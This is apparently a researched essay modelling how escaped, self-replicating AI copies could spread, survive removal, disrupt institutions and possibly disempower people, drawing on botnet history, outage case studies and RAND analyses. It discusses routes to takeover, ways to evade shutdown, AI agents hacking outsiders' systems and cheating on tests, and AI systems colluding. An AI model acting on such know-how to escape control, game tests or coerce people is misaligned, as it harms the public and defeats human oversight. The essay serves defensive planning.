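Asghari and his colleagues calculated that in a typical country the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by only 37% a year, which means that an infection lasted more than two years on average. Conficker blocked connections to security companies' websites, and the Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* reports that some machines were reinfected after cleaning. Countries where more people used unlicensed software tended to do worse. National centres for cleaning up botnets, such as Germany's BotFrei, made no measurable difference, according to The Register (2015). Some internet providers may not have bothered with the cleanup because the botnet no longer did anything. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining machines "might remain infected forever".

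Conficker's long life shows that if copies on neglected machines cause the owners no trouble, many will stay there for years. It doesn't show that defenders would fail against a dangerous population, because they had ended the danger from Conficker before they cleaned most of the infected machines. Even an abandoned botnet can keep spreading. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update that disabled most of Mozi, a botnet of household devices. More than two years later, the rest was still infecting new machines.

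### What an AI population would change

An AI agent can look for another way into a patched machine, so a patch lowers its chance of success without bringing it to zero. Patched machines may therefore remain targets, in which case the copies would take longer to run out of targets.

Cleaning infected machines would also be harder. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, copies shared the passwords they found, so a copy on one machine could log in to another with a password that a different copy had stolen. The researchers warn that surviving copies could retake machines their owners had cleaned. Defenders would therefore have to change passwords across the whole network before the remaining copies could use the stolen ones.

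The Conficker worm could stay on a computer for years because it cost the owner almost nothing. But an AI copy is large and uses a lot of power. If it occupied a data-centre processor worth $2 an hour for as long as the average Conficker infection lasted, it would cost the owner about $37,000, which few owners would overlook.

Copies without a processor of their own are light enough to hide like ordinary malware, but they need another machine to run the model. If defenders shut down the five machines that were supposed to run the model for Guan and colleagues' worm, and blocked access to any others outside the network, the remaining copies couldn't reason. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the hijacked machines wouldn't neutralise the worm, since the others would share the work, but this can't be true of every subset.

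The copies most likely to last would therefore be small models on neglected machines, and natural selection would favour the ones hardest to find.

### How fast removal would have to be

If a population of copies would double in time T if no copies were removed, defenders can shrink it by removing copies fast enough that the average copy lasts less than about 1.44T (T ÷ ln 2).

| Population | Doubling time | Average survival below which it shrinks |
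|---|---|---|
| Mirai, first hours | 76 minutes | Under 2 hours |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | About 30 hours | About 43 hours |
| Small models on household devices, assuming 3 days to double | 3 days | About 4 days |

The 43-hour figure for Guan and colleagues' worm assumes that it doubled at a steady rate, spreading from one machine to half the network in five days. Nobody could have removed Mirai within two hours, but a trained security team could plausibly find and clean an office machine within 43 hours. Household owners are much slower, so a botnet of their devices could grow even if it doubled only once every few months.

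These limits apply only once somebody has noticed the outbreak. OpenAI found the breach of the Australian Medicare portal about two months after it happened. In two months, a population that doubled every three days could double 20 times and grow from one copy to about a million, if it didn't run out of machines first.

Copies that used a commercial model through an account would be the quickest to remove, because the model's developer could close the account within minutes of recognising them, without knowing where they were. Cloud companies could shut down copies of open-weight models on their own machines, but universities, smaller companies and home users would each have to remove copies from their own processors.

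Patching would work more slowly but would also protect machines that the copies had not reached. In the simple model for independent copies, fixing half the usable targets halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, so each remaining copy has to survive twice as long to replace itself.

Seizing a botnet's command servers works less well when infected machines pass orders to each other. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* describes how security researchers took over the Waledac botnet in 2010, and its successor, Kelihos, appeared three months later. They took over Kelihos several times, and each time its operator rebuilt it to be more robust. Kelihos ended in 2017, when Spanish police arrested the operator. AI copies that could each act without orders would have no central server to seize, and there might be nobody to arrest.

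Removing many copies at once could work where removing the same number gradually would fail. Suppose a population of 4,000 cooperating copies has a critical size of 463, below which it tends to shrink, and defenders remove 90% of the copies in a single day. The 400 survivors should dwindle, even if defenders never find them all. But if each copy could multiply by itself, doubling every three days, the 400 would be back to 4,000 in about ten days. So before defenders could safely stop looking, they would need to know whether the copies could multiply without cooperating.

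### Shutting down the internet and other last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do if all this failed. He assumes that an AI has spread worldwide and is about to cause a catastrophe. He covers only measures that one country could take quickly and that could reach the whole world, so he leaves out cutting power to particular data centres.

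One option is to shut down the internet. The easiest part to attack may be the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers store its records, so most names would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another option is to stop networks from exchanging routing information, which would require control of most of the world's largest network companies.

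Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables were in use or planned in early 2025. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

Shutting down the internet would also leave every existing copy running. The copies would find it harder to spread and cooperate, but people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Some administrators faced a similar problem in 1988, when they disconnected their machines to protect them from the Morris worm and so missed the emails explaining how to remove it. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies would lose a network they depend on.

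The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be better protected than most buildings. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack might cripple people's ability to respond while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

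Vermeer has more hope for AI built to fight the rogue AI, though he calls the idea speculative. He describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down the rogue copies and delete them. The hunter could run on whole data centres, which would give it a great advantage over rogue copies that had to find processors wherever they could. But Vermeer worries that a hunter independent enough to win might also escape human control, and that a tightly controlled one might lose.

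An old precedent for such software is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. An AI that could change its approach would be harder to predict than Welchia, which followed fixed instructions.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They similarly thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread widely.

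Vermeer's pessimism about the worst case applies much less to an outbreak of a few thousand copies. He assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its hardware, which no current system can do. He also leaves out local measures, such as isolating parts of a network, though he says they are likely to be critical to any overall strategy. These measures would matter most early on, while the copies were still few enough for defenders to find.

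### Warning signs

Using them early requires some warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

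Unauthorised resource acquisition is the closest to rogue proliferation. It includes an AI system gaining access it wasn't given, recruiting people to help it, or moving data out to establish itself elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say monitoring can reveal it through unusual requests to other software, unexpected network connections, requests for extra permissions, and attempts to send data out.

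Their scale runs from Level 0, where nobody has observed any of the seven behaviours, to Level 5, where containment has failed and large-scale harm is occurring. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology later placed three incidents from the summer of 2026 at this level. Level 3 requires several incidents that show a consistent pattern, or two of the behaviours occurring together in one system. At Level 4, incidents are widespread and have caused measurable harm.

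On that definition, the summer's events arguably reached Level 3. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into outsiders' systems while pursuing assigned tasks, and OpenAI's agents combined unauthorised access with attempts to fool a scorer. The case against is that most of the break-ins happened during hacking tests rather than ordinary use. The scale was published in February without an assessment of the current level.

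They also admit that a warning may come too late. By Level 4, systems with the problem may already be running in many places, and AI can act faster than people can respond. The levels also mostly describe how AI systems behave and give little indication of whether a population of them is growing, so a thousand copies that defenders are steadily removing would look worse on this scale than ten that have just begun to double.

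To detect growth, defenders would need to estimate how many copies there were, how long each lasted and how often one produced another. Counting the copies they found could mislead them, because the count also rises when more people look. Decoy machines that wait for intruders are a steadier measure, as long as the number of decoys stays the same. By its second day, Mirai made half of the scans of its type that one group of decoys recorded. AI copies that chose their targets carefully would make far fewer scans, so decoys might not detect them until much later.

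## How the spread would disrupt institutions

By the time defenders detected an outbreak, copies of the AI might already be running in hospitals, banks and government offices. The harm would depend more on what people used the infected machines for than on how many the copies controlled. An institution can lose the use of its computers either because they stop working or because nobody can be sure that the information they show is true.

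Doubt does the most damage when people can't trust proof of identity, because so many other systems rely on it. A hospital pharmacy accepts a prescription because someone logged in with a doctor's password. If a copy of the AI has stolen that password, a false prescription looks the same as a real one. Banks likewise release money to whoever presents the right credentials, so an office that can't trust its own logins has to stop making payments or risk paying the wrong people. If it also can't collect money, it will eventually run out.

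Wrong records are often worse than missing ones. A nurse will ask a patient about allergies if the record is missing, but may not if the record is there and wrong. Staff need working communications both to do their ordinary jobs and to organise repairs. They can often run pumps, laboratory machines and other physical equipment by hand, but this takes more people, and those people have to know how.

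No AI population is known to have disrupted an institution in this way. The best evidence comes from two cases with other causes: a software fault that stopped millions of machines in 2024, and a criminal attack in 2022 that left a government unable to trust its own systems.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a routine update with an error that made Windows machines crash. It replaced the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the error affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

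So few machines caused so much disruption because large organisations doing essential work had bought the software. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies and 43 of the 50 states, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), a CrowdStrike executive's statement to Congress. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and shops closed. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports that some banks had trouble processing transactions, while at others customers couldn't reach their accounts or staff couldn't log in. *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) includes an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

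The same fault affected emergency services differently from place to place. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that people in Phoenix and Portland could still call 911, and that operators handled the calls without their computer systems. In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls didn't get through, and the police gave out other numbers. Police in Columbus couldn't look up number plates from their cars. The telephone networks seem to have kept working.

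Replacing the faulty file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Some fetched the new file after one or more restarts. For each of the others, somebody had to go to the machine, start it in a restricted mode, delete the faulty file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they might need a recovery key first.

Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe what happened at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in rural North Carolina. The update caused 8,647 crashes and hit about 60% of ECU Health's 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but 729 needed repair by hand. At 20 minutes each, that would be 243 hours of work, or one shift for about 30 people. ECU Health had enough people, and most devices were working again within 24 hours. It was also lucky that the fault struck at night, when many of the servers that deliver patients'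 records were not in use, so the records stayed available.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used outside scans of hospitals' internet services and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. At least 239 of the 1,098 services that failed dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. About 58% of the outages the researchers timed with their main method ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The timing suggests that CrowdStrike was the cause, but the researchers did not confirm this with each hospital.

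Delta Air Lines took longer than most to recover. Its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reports. The programs on them then had to synchronise with each other. Delta said the slowest to do so was the system that makes sure every flight has a full crew in the right place. The airline had enough crew members, but it couldn't reliably match them to its planes. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days and expected to lose $380 million in revenue, according to Fortune (2024).

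CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines running its software was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A fault that lasted 78 minutes took about ten days to clear up, even though nobody was trying to prevent the repairs.

### The attack on Costa Rica's government

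Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti used it against Costa Rica's Finance Ministry, which collects taxes and pays public employees. On 18 April the ministry lost its online tax system and the system that customs officers use to process imports and exports. INCIBE's *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that the attackers also stole a total of about 672 gigabytes of data from Costa Rican institutions, and that almost all of it was public by mid-May.

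The ministry had no alternative system it could switch on at once. It postponed the tax filing deadline, as CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* notes. Public salary payments were also at risk, according to the Council of Europe presentation *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, said private companies were "in crisis" because they had to do business by hand, Security Magazine reports.

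The government refused to pay a ransom reported at $10 million, according to The Record. Chaves's government declared a national emergency across the public sector in a decree dated 8 May, the day he took office. The science and technology ministry (MICITT), itself a victim, cites that decree in its *Decreto n.° 44487*.

At the end of May another attack hit the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund's systems were down for about two months. Doctors couldn't use the national digital health record, and patients waited longer for operations, appointments and test results. One hospital, in Ciudad Neily, spent months finding supplies for paper records and cleaning its computers before it could restore its electronic systems.

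The attacks reached 27 institutions in all, according to QCostarica's *Caja declares an institutional state of emergency due to hacks*. The government's emergency plan listed seven as severely damaged, including the finance and labour ministries, the weather institute and a municipal electricity company. The plan estimated that rebuilding would cost 13.4 billion colones, then roughly $20 million, according to The Costa Rica News' *13 Billion Colones Will Cost Costa Rica To Rehabilitate And Rebuild Systems*.

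The Finance Ministry restored the tax system first. Two months after the attack, the customs system was still down, with no date for its return, the news site QCostarica reported. The money for longer-term repairs came even more slowly. The emergency plan was approved on 21 July and the spending plans on 6 October, five months after the emergency began, according to *Informe final de gestión* (Brenes Ramírez, 2023), an official's final report from the science ministry. The emergency money also paid for nine more people on the national incident response team, bringing it to 12.

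### What the recoveries depended on

Both recoveries needed clean software and data. About 250 of ECU Health's machines were beyond simple repair, and staff restored them from a standard image, a stored copy of a working system. Many of its servers load such an image every time they start, so restarting fixed them. In Costa Rica, staff had to find and remove the attackers' software before they could trust a machine again.

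Outside help made a large difference. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers. AHA (2024), the American Hospital Association's news service, credits the recovery to special updates from Microsoft and CrowdStrike and to staff who restored machines by hand. Spain, the United States and Israel helped Costa Rica. Spain donated licences for protective software, and foreign experts worked with the social security fund's technicians.

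People also needed to reach each other. At ECU Health, specialists who link the computing and clinical staff phoned the manager or senior nurse of every unit. Many nurses had work mobile phones that the fault hadn't affected, so they could keep giving medicines when nearby computers were down.

In both cases, staff kept some services going on paper, though more slowly. Paper worked well enough for emergency calls, which need a few details at a time. Customs officers had a harder job because they had to process a country's trade for more than two months without their usual records.

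The biggest difference between the cases was whether the cause of the disruption was gone when repairs began. CrowdStrike's customers could start repairs knowing it was, but Costa Rica was still recovering from the Conti ransomware attack when its social security fund came under attack.

### What a persistent AI population would change

The argument below is based on reasoning rather than evidence. It assumes that copies of the AI survive on some of an institution's machines, or on machines nearby, and can break into the others again.

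Such a population would keep the attack from ending by reinfecting machines after they were cleaned. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 infected computers and its staff can clean 100 a day. Without reinfection, they finish in ten days. If the copies reinfect a fifth of the clean machines each day, progress stalls at 500 clean machines, because the hospital then loses 100 a day, as many as it cleans. The hospital could keep the clean machines disconnected until all of them were ready, but its staff would lose most of their use in the meantime.

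Reliable backups would be harder to find. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only after 84 days. If an intrusion went unnoticed for that long, an institution that keeps backups for 30 days would have none from before it began. The institution could still remove most hidden programs by installing fresh software and transferring only its data. But if copies of the AI had altered the data, someone would have to check it against paper files, bank statements or another institution's records.

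Outside help would probably be scarcer. The same fix worked for every CrowdStrike customer because every machine had the same fault. If copies of a rogue AI got into each network in a different way, each institution would need its own fix, and experts in Spain or the United States might be busy with problems at home. A small outbreak wouldn't have this effect, since most of the world's technicians would be free to help.

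Staff might also stop trusting messages, and could mistake a genuine instruction to disconnect a server for a trick. In both real cases, impostors exploited the disruption or were a threat. ECU Health warned its staff on the first day about scammers posing as computer technicians, and QCostarica quotes the Finance Ministry telling the public that its officials would never ask for passwords. A human fraudster can hold only a few conversations at once, but copies of an AI could hold thousands and use stolen emails to work out who normally gives orders to whom.

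The risk of impersonation could slow the repairs even if the copies forged nothing. Staff who knew that a copy could imitate their manager would have to check real messages too, by meeting in person or calling back on a number they already had. Nurses at ECU Health already knew many of the specialists who came to help, which must make impersonation harder, but a ministry's staff don't know most of its taxpayers.

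Institutions disrupted by the copies would still have their staff's knowledge, their buildings and their legal authority. Staff could write on paper, work many machines by hand and pull out network cables. The copies couldn't corrupt a backup on a disconnected disk. An institution that had practised working this way could carry on for some time, but many haven't practised. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US government's auditor, GAO, finds that federal agencies do not always plan for losing their systems or test the plans they have.

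### Who would recover slowest

The CrowdStrike outage hit many organisations that take security seriously, because they were the ones paying for the software. An organisation can therefore have good defences and still be unable to work without computers. But a large bank or technology company usually has technicians on duty, spare machines and suppliers who give it priority. It can also patch a newly discovered flaw quickly, which matters more when the attacker keeps coming back.

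Patching can take years at schools, hospitals and water systems, according to the Associated Press. A hospital can't easily take a scanner out of use for an update, and some medical equipment works only with old software. When an attack forces hospitals onto emergency procedures, they stay on them for an average of more than 24 days, at a cost of $10 million, according to figures cited by Dennis and colleagues. ECU Health recovered most of its devices from CrowdStrike's accident in a day. The two figures come from different hospitals, but they suggest that recovery takes much longer after a break-in than after an accident.

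A small water utility may have no security staff. Its operators may be able to keep water flowing by working pumps and valves by hand, but they would have to visit each site and test the water without their usual instruments. A school can teach without computers more easily than a hospital can treat patients without them, though the school still needs a way to pay its teachers.

Institutions don't always fix these weaknesses after a crisis. In May 2023, a year after the emergency decree, the Contraloría General de la República's *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (2023) found that Costa Rica's Health Ministry still had no process for managing cybersecurity risks. US agencies had not yet carried out 528 of the 1,624 cybersecurity recommendations that GAO had made since 2010. Copies of the AI could survive in institutions like these and spread from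 there back into the better-defended organisations that exchange data with them.

### Working on someone else's terms

Costa Rica's customs service lost its computer system, but it still took its orders from the government, which could refuse the ransom and accept months of disruption. In 2016, ransomware hit Hollywood Presbyterian, a hospital in Los Angeles. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the attack shut the hospital down for ten days and that it eventually paid the attackers $17,000. The hospital paid to get its systems back, and the attackers had no further say in how it treated patients.

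A population of copies that stayed could impose conditions for much longer, even without making a demand. Suppose copies are running on a water utility's servers, and the last attempt to remove them knocked out the pump controls for a week. The managers might reasonably decide to leave them alone. The utility would still pump water and send bills, but its managers would have given up the decision about what runs on their servers.

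If copies of a rogue AI altered the system that approves claims at a benefits office, the staff might send every payment on time but no longer decide who got the money. This would be harder to notice than a halt in payments, when claimants complain within days and everyone knows that something needs repair. People who wrongly received money would have no reason to complain, and those who wrongly lost it may think the office had turned them down.

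## What would have to happen for disruption to become disempowerment

A water utility that puts up with AI copies on its servers has lost control of those servers, but the rest of the country can still send engineers, lend equipment and vote out the ministers who let the problem grow. Disruption would become disempowerment only if these wider means of recovery also failed and kept failing.

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, an even worse outcome than disempowerment, through nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that they concluded it would be very hard but not impossible. An AI system would succeed only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that could bring it about, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could carry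 on without people afterwards.

Disempowerment is easier in some ways because nobody has to die, so the copies could keep relying on people to run the power stations. But it has to last, even though people would keep trying to reverse it. Once an outbreak is disrupting institutions, whether people succeed in reversing it depends on seven further conditions.

### Enough capable copies

People can work around a small or weak population of rogue AIs, even if it does a lot of damage. How many copies it would take to disempower people depends on how capable the copies are. In his argument from numbers, Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of copies, each about as good as a person at remote work. A rogue population with 1% of the world's AI processors could run about 300,000 agents at once, which is fewer than the British civil service employs. To direct even one large country, these agents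 would have to be much better or faster than human officials, or get people to do most of the work.

*What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares four published stories about escaped AI, and they differ a lot on this point. In the mildest, the first systems to escape are weak and everyone knows about them. Governments respond by nationalising computing and telecommunications, and the rogue systems end up as one problem among many. In the two deadliest stories, the AI keeps improving after it escapes. In one, copies still inside the developer do the research. In the other, the AI trains itself on a billion hijacked devices, which is hard to believe with present hardware. That many cheap household devices would have less computing power than one large AI data centre, and home internet connections are too slow for them to work well as one machine.

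### Common aims or coordination

A threat works only if whoever makes it can also call it off. If a government gives in to one group of copies and another group goes on attacking, the government has gained nothing and has no reason to give in again. To coerce anyone, the copies need either the same aims or a way to make and keep agreements.

Copies of a single model might agree without negotiating, because they would tend to reach the same conclusions. But people may have given them different instructions. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, the scenario based on *AI 2027*, 70% of about 100,000 rogue systems are trying to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. The systems trying to earn money might well oppose the destructive ones, because they need customers and working banks, and a collapse would ruin their business.

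Systems with different goals could still form an alliance. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario in which an American model called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, then joins forces with the leading Chinese model. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so they cooperate. Such an alliance is fragile, and defenders might break it by offering one side a separate deal.

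### A hold on something people cannot do without

People can't easily switch off the electricity grid, the water supply or the payment system, so AI copies that control one of these can make every attempt to remove them harmful to the people who rely on it.

The copies' leverage depends on how long people can go without the system and how long they need to replace it. If a city has three days of stored water, copies that control its pumps have leverage if the utility needs a week to get the pumps working by hand, but not if it needs only a day. Costa Rica managed without its customs system for more than two months, which suggests that even important systems can give an attacker less leverage than they seem to. Manual controls, stored supplies and disconnected backups all reduce that leverage.

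Governments may not know in advance where they are most exposed. In RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents, participants wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it. They didn't know which infrastructure that was, so they used the US government's general list of critical sectors instead.

### Survival through a determined shutdown

A copy of a rogue AI can survive a shutdown but control nothing, for example as a file on a disconnected disk. To keep control of a power grid, copies have to keep running and stay connected to it the whole time people are trying to remove them. This is much harder than hiding, because the grid's engineers know which machines control it.

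The engineers still need a way to shut those machines down. The participants in RAND's exercise thought the US government had little ability to do this for vehicles, robots and industrial controls, and would need help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines. AI companies are building kill switches for their own systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

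Scenarios differ on how far a shutdown would get. In the story about a billion hijacked devices, an attempt to lock down the internet stops the law-abiding companies and causes a global recession, but most of the other networks keep running. In the AI Futures Project scenario, governments switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for months under a treaty that the AI systems support, and the economy suffers badly but doesn't collapse. We can't learn much from either story about what would happen if governments tried a shutdown against real resistance.

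### Power, chips and repairs

Every copy of the AI needs electricity and working hardware. A data centre that loses its grid connection can usually run on generators for a few days, until the fuel runs out. Chips last longer, but if a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years.

The research group AI Impacts argues that this dependence would give a powerful AI a strong reason not to kill everyone. If it killed the people who run the grid and make the chips, it would destroy what keeps it running. It might think it could do their work itself, but it couldn't be confident without first testing whether it could rebuild the whole supply chain. Capable robot hands would help, but dexterity alone isn't enough to make a chip.

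This is a good argument against extinction, at least until robots can do nearly everything, but a much weaker one against disempowerment, because the people could stay at work. The copies could pay them, deceive them about who they were working for, or threaten them. Staff at a power station may keep it running anyway, since their own families use the electricity.

People who keep the machines running also keep some power over the AI copies that run on them. They could strike, sabotage equipment or refuse to deliver chips, and each refusal would show other people that they could refuse too. The copies would be safe from this only if they could replace those workers or punish them.

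### Defenders' own AI

Lawful AI systems will probably have far more computing power than rogue ones. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes the hopeful view that, if people learn to align AI reliably, the aligned systems can fight as hard as the rogue ones and should win because they have more computing power. The post objects that this view assumes people have an AI they can trust completely, and that nothing this AI builds will go rogue.

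The AI Futures Project scenario is more specific about the advantages on each side. An aligned AI can prove its honesty more easily because it is telling the truth, and it can count on human support, which brings computing power. A misaligned AI doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law, and it can concentrate on whatever is easier to attack than to defend.

Defenders could lose most of their advantage in numbers if their AI agents have to wait for human approval. If the rogue copies have 1% of the computing power, the defenders have 99 times as much. But if the defenders let only one in a hundred of their agents act without approval, the two sides have about the same number of agents acting at full speed.

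In the scenario, America's trusted AI eventually overtakes the rogue systems, largely because the United States has far more computing power. It makes a deal with them anyway, because they could still kill a great many people. The rogue systems agree to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of outer space. All the parties' AI systems help design a new AI, which runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the agreement. This outcome is partway to disempowerment because, although people go on living well, most never learn of the agreement and nobody can easily undo it.

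### Governments that do not act together in time

A country can remove the AI from its own machines and still be attacked by copies running in another country's data centres. If all the major powers acted together, the copies would have few places left with much computing power.

RAND ran its exercise four times in 2025, with current and former US officials and policy analysts playing the president's senior advisers. It began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that left 26 people dead in Los Angeles. The advisers didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they thought the attack was an act of war and wanted to prepare for a fight over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and a week of game time passed before they learned that AI agents were behind the attack. In a real outbreak,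 a population that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold in a week.

The exercise is better evidence about preparation than about the likely outcome. In the scenario, the agents spread worldwide whatever the advisers did, and nobody played the Chinese government. Officials who remember the summer of 2026 would probably suspect an AI sooner. The advisers also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

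Some governments might not want to act, even if they knew the cause. In the AI Futures Project scenario, over a dozen countries run Agent-4 themselves because they fear American dominance more than they fear the AI.

### Four routes to lasting control

The most direct route is coercion. Copies that control critical systems could threaten to cut off service unless they are left alone, then gradually demand more. But a threat to black out a whole country isn't very believable if the blackout would also stop the copies, so they would have to punish one region or industry at a time. They would also have to keep control of these systems while engineers spent years building replacements.

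Disempowerment could also follow an unplanned collapse, if competing copies kept breaking the systems that people need to repair everything else. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophes, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, from existential ones, which are irreversible. They cite research that estimates a permanent collapse of civilisation is extremely unlikely. This route is also doubtful because the copies need electricity. A collapse deep enough to stop people from rebuilding would probably shut down the data centres too, and the survivors could then rebuild without interference. The danger would return only if they switched infected machines back on.

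Third, copies could gain influence by being useful. They could earn money, hire people and offer their services to politicians or governments. Agent-4 does this after the United States and China have both shut it down. It had treated escape as a last resort, because an escaped copy of its weights would have little computing power and no strong allies. It releases its weights publicly and writes to leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States. Their governments then give it hardware and protection.

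Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. The figure is part of the story, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says the events feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic".

The last route is to capture the data centres that train and run the strongest AI. These belong to the AI companies and contain what escaped copies lack, which is hardware, strong models and the means to train better ones. The defenders' best AI runs there too. Escaped copies that got in, or that found allies among the models already there, would no longer lack these resources. Escape and the danger inside AI companies are therefore linked, because a rogue deployment inside a company could help copies escape, and escaped copies could help a rogue deployment inside a company.

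Something like the first half of this has already happened. OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of its research clusters before the company noticed and stopped them. They were trying to cheat on a test, and Wiblin suggests that such a motive could be enough to start a rogue deployment. Training rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

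| Condition | Coercion | Collapse | Money and allies | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough capable copies | Needed | Needed, though they could be less capable | A few very capable ones might do | Comes with the hardware |
| Common aims or coordination | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed, but easier with one model |
| Hold on essentials | Needed | Needed, as lasting damage | Not needed at first | Not needed at first |
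| Survival through a shutdown | Needed | Needed until people can't recover | Allies might prevent the shutdown | Needed, at a known address |
| Upkeep | Coerced people could provide it | Needed without a working society | Paid people or host governments | Company staff, while deceived |
| Defenders' AI fails | Needed | Needed | Needed | Partly met by the capture itself |
| Governments fail to act together | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, perhaps only briefly |

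Capturing the data centres is the most worrying of the four routes because it would meet several conditions at once. It is also the route where a single company could do the most to stop the copies, if it noticed in time.

### Why multiplying the odds can mislead

If coerced people would provide the upkeep, six conditions for coercion remain. If each had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be about 1.6%, the same figure as for the six steps from one running copy to disempowerment.

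But the conditions probably aren't independent, because far greater capability would help with most of them. More capable copies could coordinate better, find stronger holds, survive more attacks and outwit the defenders' AI. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes this capable. If it does, each condition has a 90% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of all six is now

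0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

This is 17 times as high. Mariami Tkeshelashvili's team at the Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. An official who multiplied the six chances as if they were independent could estimate the risk at well below 5% when it was far above it.

Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. An attack on the power grid would give the copies leverage over people, but it might also frighten governments into working together. If such an attack cut the chance that governments fail to act together from 50% to 10%, and the other conditions stayed independent, the chance of meeting all six conditions would fall to about 0.3%. A large population also has more copies for defenders to find.

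The dispute over Vermeer's four requirements for extinction is partly about how they depend on each other. He treats each as a separate obstacle. In the discussion below *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to his team's work, the author argues that once an AI has control over people, the rest is easy. It could order some of them to build weapons or attack others, and it would have no need to hurry. That is plausible once control is complete, but it doesn't make control easier to gain. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps by accident.

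Having more than one route raises the total chance. If each of the four routes had a 1.6% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 6%. The real total would probably be lower because the routes share so many conditions. But anyone can make the result look small by splitting the conditions more finely and giving each part a 50% chance. Adding a seventh condition this way would cut 1.6% to 0.8%, even though the actual risk would be the same.

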